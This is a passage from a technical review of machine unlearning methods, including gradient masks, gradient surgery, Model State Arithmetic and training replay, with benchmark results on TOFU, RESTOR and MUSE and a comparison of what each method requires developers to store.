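*SalUn* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early gradient mask. The developer calculates the gradient of the loss on the target data, then uses relabelling or another removal method to adjust only the parameters whose gradient entries are large, whether positive or negative. Fan and colleagues wanted to make removal more stable, because methods that worked when removing 10% of CIFAR-10 did not necessarily work at 50%. When they removed random images from CIFAR-10, SalUn came within 0.2 percentage points of retraining.

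SalUn's mask takes no account of the retained data, although a parameter can matter a great deal to both. Dine, Furon and Faure (2025), in *Improving Unlearning with Model Updates Probably Aligned with Gradients*, therefore compare two gradients. One belongs to a removal loss, which falls as the network forgets, and the other to the loss on retained data. If a parameter's two entries have the same sign, moving the parameter in the opposite direction lowers both losses. The mask is 1 for those parameters and 0 for the others:

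step = −mask ⊙ (0.05 × removal gradient + 0.95 × retained gradient)

Dine and colleagues used the weights 0.05 and 0.95 in their experiments. They call a step feasible if, to a first approximation, it raises neither loss. They prove that at the best trade-off between the two losses, no parameter has matching signs. In their experiments, the mask let fewer parameters change as removal went on.

#### Allowing for noise

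Developers calculate gradients on small batches, so each entry is only an estimate and may have the wrong sign. Dine and colleagues treat it as the true value plus bell-shaped noise. If φ_U and φ_C are the chances that the true removal and retained entries are positive, the chance that their signs agree is

φ_U × φ_C + (1 − φ_U) × (1 − φ_C)

The table applies this to four parameters, with noise that has a standard deviation of 1:

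| Removal gradient | Retained gradient | Chance that signs agree | Simple mask | Mask with threshold 0.3 | Focus vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | +2 | 96% | change | change | × 0.96 |
| +2 | +0.1 | 54% | change | change | × 0.54 |
| +0.1 | −0.1 | just under 50% | keep | change | × 0.50 |
| +2 | −2 | 4% | keep | keep | × 0.04 |

The simple mask treats the first two parameters alike, although the second has a chance of agreement only slightly above 0.5. A second version changes a parameter only if its chance of agreement exceeds a threshold. The default threshold of 0.3 is looser than the simple mask, which corresponds to 0.5, even though Dine and colleagues describe this version as changing only what is certain to be safe. The third version, the focus vector, multiplies each entry by its chance of agreement. This gives the average result of a random mask whose probabilities depend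 on the evidence. The random mask in partial reversal instead gives every entry in a layer the same probability.

In a VGG16 network, the signs probably agreed for about a quarter of the parameters and probably disagreed for another quarter. For the remaining half, the chance of agreement was close to 50%, so the focus vector halved the step.

The method estimates the noise from the running averages of squared gradients that the Adam optimiser keeps. These averages include the size of the gradient as well as its noise, so they overestimate the noise and make the method too cautious. If both gradients of a parameter were constant and had the same sign, the method would calculate a 73% chance of agreement instead of 100%.

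Dine and colleagues prove that with the focus vector, a small enough step raises neither loss on average over batches. The proof assumes that the two batch gradients are perpendicular on average. They measured inner products of about 0.00001 and below, but these are hard to interpret without the lengths of the gradients. The guarantee covers one step at a time and does not specify how small the step must be. It also covers only the average loss, so the loss on a single retained class could still rise, and it does not show that the network ends up close to a retrained one.

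#### Results

Dine and colleagues added their masks to three existing removal methods. The table shows a form of relabelling that also trains on retained data, applied to VGG16 after a request to remove a random 10% of CIFAR-10's training images:

| Network | Accuracy on target training images | Test accuracy | Attack success | Same answer as retrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% | 92.7% | 0.91 | 93.0% |
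| Retrained | 92.9% | 92.5% | 0.84 | 100% |
| Relabelling | 97.8% | 92.8% | 0.89 | 93.2% |
| With SalUn mask | 97.9% | 92.8% | 0.89 | 93.4% |
| With simple mask | 95.5% | 92.2% | 0.69 | 91.8% |
| With focus vector | 93.6% | 91.7% | 0.77 | 90.6% |

Attack success is the share of target images that a simple membership inference attack identifies as training data. The last column is the share of target images that the network and the retrained one put in the same class.

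The focus vector brought target accuracy within a point of the retrained network's, while SalUn's mask made no difference. But the resulting network's predictions matched the retrained network's on fewer images than the original's had, so it reached the right accuracy partly by misclassifying images that the retrained network classified correctly. Its attack score also fell below the retrained network's, which suggests that the unlearning went too far.

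The gain depends on the underlying unlearning method. With SCRUB, the focus vector reduced the gap in target accuracy only from 5.6 to 5.2 points. When Dine and colleagues added the simple mask to a mixture of gradient ascent on target data and ordinary training on retained data, test accuracy on SVHN fell from 94.8% to 76.0%, which they attribute to noisy signs. The focus vector kept accuracy at 93.4%. It made removal about 22% slower, compared with 55% for SalUn when SalUn needed an extra gradient.

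None of these masks acts on recorded updates, but the same test could choose which entries of an update to subtract. Subtracting a positive entry lowers the parameter, which reduces the loss on the retained data if the gradient of that loss is also positive. A developer could subtract only the entries whose sign matches that gradient. This would require access to retained data. It would also require a complete log, because the right entries are not known until the request arrives, so the storage saving of random masks would be lost.

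### Setting a tolerance for harm

A trained network already fits its retained data well, so a rule against any harm leaves little room for forgetting. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Utility-Preserving Machine Unlearning with Implicit Gradient Surgery*, let the developer choose a tolerance ε for how fast a step may raise the retained loss. With removal gradient g_U and retained gradient g_R, the network moves against the direction

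d = g_U + λ × g_R, where λ = (−g_R · g_U − ε) / |g_R|²

If this λ is negative, it becomes zero. When ε is zero and the gradients conflict, the formula cuts out the part of g_U that would raise the retained loss, which is why researchers call the technique gradient surgery. The table shows what different tolerances do when g_U is (3, −4) and g_R is (0, 2). The changes in loss are approximate, and the learning rate multiplies both:

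| Tolerance ε | Direction d | Fall in removal loss | Rise in retained loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3, 0) | 9 | 0 |
| 2 | (3, −1) | 13 | 2 |
| 8 or more | (3, −4) | 25 | 8 |

If the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, a tolerance of zero stops removal. Over many steps, the retained loss rises by at most roughly the sum of each step's tolerance times its learning rate.

Calculating both gradients separately nearly doubles the computation. Zhou and colleagues avoid this by adjusting λ according to the retained loss. They raise λ if the last step increased that loss by more than the tolerance, and lower it otherwise. The developer then needs only one gradient, for the two losses combined.

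They tested this with relabelling on ResNet18, removing a class from CIFAR-10. The implicit version had a test accuracy of 94.3%, compared with 94.7% for a retrained network, 93.7% for explicit surgery and 91.0% for relabelling with a fixed λ. It took about a third less time than explicit surgery. Zhou and colleagues think it also did better because its λ changes more steadily from batch to batch. Every method had a target accuracy under 2% and the same membership attack score, so the test mainly shows how well each method preserved performance.

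### Why a full log is impractical for language models

For a language model with 8 billion parameters, one recorded update at two bytes per parameter takes up 16 gigabytes, as much as the model itself. A log of 100,000 steps takes up 1.6 petabytes. Masks that drop 75% of the entries reduce this to 400 terabytes, plus the space needed to record the positions of the remaining entries. Adding up each batch's updates over several epochs saves space for image classifiers, but it would help little here because developers usually train a language model on most of its data only about once.

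*Revisiting the Past* reports that, as far as its authors know, nobody has implemented amnesiac unlearning for a large language model. Its own method, Model State Arithmetic (MSA), uses the checkpoints that developers already save in case training fails.

### Model State Arithmetic

The developer takes a checkpoint from before the model trained on the target data and trains it briefly on that data alone. The resulting change in the parameters is the forget vector, an estimate of what the target data did to the model. The developer then subtracts a multiple of it from the finished model:

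w_new = w_final − α × forget vector + β × retain vector

In this formula, α is a scale factor, not the learning rate. The retain vector is optional. The developer makes it like the forget vector, but trains the checkpoint on a sample of retained data, usually the same size as the target data. The computation therefore grows with the size of the target data, not the size of the whole training set.

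The forget vector comes only from target examples, so subtracting it does not undo a batch that also held retained examples, but it can still overshoot. In the one-parameter model that trained on 10 and then on three 2s, the forget vector equals the recorded update from the 10, so the right α is again 1/8.

#### Fictional authors

TOFU is a benchmark of questions about 200 fictional authors. *Revisiting the Past* fine-tuned models on all of them and then removed 20. GPT-4o, acting as judge, compared each answer with the true answer, several wrong ones and the answer of a model that never trained on the 20 authors. A human check of 200 judgements agreed with GPT-4o in 96% of cases. These are the results for OLMo-2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters:

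| Model | Target questions: true answer not the closest | Target questions: retrained model's answer the closest | Retained authors: correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 19% | 14% | 94% |
| Retrained | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| MSA | 84% | 42% | 82% |
| Task vector | 53% | 26% | 82% |
| NPO | 71% | 30% | 76% |
| RMU | 92% | 8% | 94% |

NPO trains the model to make the target answers less likely, and RMU disrupts its internal features for the target text. RMU forgets more of the target text than MSA and keeps more of the rest, but the model often refuses questions about the removed authors, which could reveal who they were. MSA comes closest to the retrained model's answers, but does so on fewer than half of the questions. A second retrained model might also fall well short of 99%, because it could invent different answers about authors it had never seen.

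A task vector is the older form of the same arithmetic. The developer trains the finished model further on the target data, rather than an earlier checkpoint, and subtracts the change. *Revisiting the Past* argues that this gives a poor estimate of the data's effect because the finished model has already learned the data. With Llama-3.1-8B, the task vector forgot almost as much as MSA but left only 51% of answers about retained authors correct, compared with 92% when MSA used the pretrained base model as its checkpoint. The advantage was much smaller in a test on a 1-billion-parameter model that had to forget only 1% of the authors. There, the task vector matched the retrained model's answers on 40% of questions and MSA on 35% to 38%.

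#### False facts and books

RESTOR tests whether unlearning can repair a model trained on misinformation about real people and things. The training cut Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on 1,051 questions from 64.8% to 44.3%. MSA restored it to 64.0%, while the task vector raised it only to 44.5%.

MSA's figure is less impressive than it looks because the misinformation came last in training. The checkpoint from just before it was the clean model, which a developer could have restored directly. Training that checkpoint on the misinformation again also largely repeats the original training, so subtracting the change gives back the clean model. MSA still reached 59.4% in a better test, which used the base model from before instruction training.

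In MUSE-Books, the model trains on 29 books and has to forget four of them. The benchmark's privacy score is 0 if a membership attack works equally well on the unlearned model and a retrained one, negative if too much of the data's influence remains, and positive if too much is removed. With OLMo-2-7B, the original model scored −100, the task vector −84 and MSA +15. A mixture of gradient ascent and training on retained data came closer to zero, at −9, but scored only 0.45 for knowledge of the retained books, compared with 0.65 for MSA and 0.67 for the retrained model.

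#### How old the checkpoint can be

OLMo's developers released checkpoints from throughout its pretraining, which covered about 4 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). *Revisiting the Past* used five of them:

| Checkpoint, in tokens of pretraining | TOFU: matches retrained model | TOFU: retained authors | RESTOR accuracy | MUSE: retained books | MUSE: privacy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
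| 500 billion | 31% | 64% | 45.7% | 0.51 | +56 |
| 2,207 billion | 40% | 85% | 46.2% | 0.45 | +74 |
| 3,691 billion | 44% | 85% | 47.3% | 0.63 | +28 |
| 3,859 billion | 45% | 83% | 47.6% | 0.59 | +23 |
| Last before target data | 42% | 82% | 47.8% | 0.65 | +15 |

On RESTOR, where the clean model scored 49.8% and the corrupted one 37.6%, even the oldest checkpoint undid about two-thirds of the damage. On the other two benchmarks, checkpoints a few hundred billion tokens back worked about as well as the latest on most measures, but using the oldest ones lost much more of the knowledge the model was supposed to keep.

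A checkpoint from after the model first trained on the target data works less well than one from before. In one test, a small Llama model was trained on TOFU and then on about 20 million tokens of ordinary web text. MSA matched the retrained model's answers on 45% of questions with a checkpoint from before TOFU and on 37% with one from just after it.

### A scale factor or a mask

Both α and a mask can limit how much the developer subtracts, but α scales every entry instead of leaving some out. The developer must set the sparsity of a masked log before training, but can try many values of α on the same forget vector with almost no extra computation. *Revisiting the Past* tried values from 0.5 to 3. Values above 1 subtract more than the whole vector, which a mask cannot do.

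Choosing α still requires a good test. On TOFU, *Revisiting the Past* chose it partly by how well the answers to held-out questions matched the retrained model's. A developer who needs MSA has no retrained model, so MSA's results may be somewhat better than that developer could achieve in practice, though the competing methods had the same help.

Cai, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, combine the two ideas by giving each parameter its own scale factor:

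weight = |target gradient| / (|target gradient| + |retained gradient|)

If an entry's gradients are 3 and 1, the developer subtracts 75% of it. A second version squares the gradients first, which raises this to 90% and moves the weights closer to a mask of zeros and ones. Cai and colleagues found that most of the changes to the 30 parameters that plain subtraction would raise most would also increase the loss on the retained data. The effect on that loss varied by parameter, so no single α could correct it. They report that their weights consistently outperformed plain subtraction on TOFU and MUSE. But the weights don't depend on the gradients' signs, so they also shrink changes that would have helped the retained data.

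In *Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose another method related to the forget vector. They train a model to memorise the target data and then move the parameters in the opposite direction, which avoids the instability of gradient ascent.

### Replaying the training steps

A developer can also log how to repeat each step instead of what it changed. *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) records 32 bytes for each small batch, including the random seed, learning rate and step number, along with an ordered list of the examples. To remove data, the developer loads the last checkpoint from before the first target example and reruns the later steps. A blank example with zero weight replaces each target example, so the other examples keep their positions.

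This avoids overshoot, because the replay calculates every later update afresh. In the one-parameter model, it gives exactly the retrained value. X tested it on three language models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. In every test, the replay from a dataset without the target examples produced the same model and optimiser state, bit for bit, as a separate run of the same altered training. Both runs used largely the same code, so the comparison would not expose an error in that code. Each test ran on a single GPU, whereas large models train on many.

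For the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the log took up 4.1 megabytes, plus 11.1 gigabytes for a checkpoint. Recording all 1,266 updates at two bytes per parameter would have taken about 7 terabytes.

Replay saves much computation only if the target data first appeared late in training. Removing a random 5% of the examples from that model took 3,136 seconds, compared with 3,183 for the original training, because the second step already involved a target example. If m examples lie at random positions in a single pass through the data, the developer must repeat on average about m/(m + 1) of the training, which is half for one example and 95% for 20. With five epochs, removing even one example requires repeating about 90% on average, since the example first appears somewhere in the first epoch.

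X's tests show that the replay is exact, but they don't show that it changes what a model can answer. After X removed 400 of TOFU's 4,000 examples from a Llama model, the model's scores on the removed questions were almost the same as before. The model may have learned little about TOFU's fictional authors to begin with, because its peak learning rate was a hundredth of the one used in *Revisiting the Past*.

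Replay also corrects the optimiser's memory, which subtraction leaves untouched. Stewart (2026), in *Form and Function*, studied this on simple problems where the loss has a single minimum, using L-BFGS, an optimiser that remembers recent changes in the gradient. When the deleted data was recent, correcting only the parameters reduced the distance to the correct combined state of parameters and memory from 331 to 123. When the data came from random points in training, the same correction increased the distance from 188 to 322. Replaying a long enough stretch of training brought it to almost zero in both cases. The numbers do not apply to neural networks, but the problem could affect any developer who keeps using the old optimiser state to train after a reversal, including during repair fine-tuning.

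### What the developer must have saved

The methods differ most in what they require before and after a request. The sizes for partial reversal and MSA are for the model with 8 billion parameters:

| Method | Saved before the request | Needed after the request |
|---|---|---|
| Partial reversal | List of batches and masked updates (400 TB) | Nothing more |
| Gradient masks and surgery | Nothing | Target data and retained data |
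| Model State Arithmetic | One checkpoint from before the target data (16 GB) | Target data, ideally also some retained data |
| Replay | Order of examples, seeds and learning rates (megabytes), and checkpoints with the optimiser's state | Retained data from the repeated steps, and the same hardware and software |

Partial reversal is the only one of these methods that works after the developer has deleted all the training data. MSA needs the least preparation of the methods that use information saved during training, but only if a suitable checkpoint exists. In all its tests, the target data was introduced after pretraining, so a clean checkpoint from before that data was always available. But a person's details may be scattered across web pages that the model trains on from the first day, in which case the only clean checkpoint is the model's random starting point.
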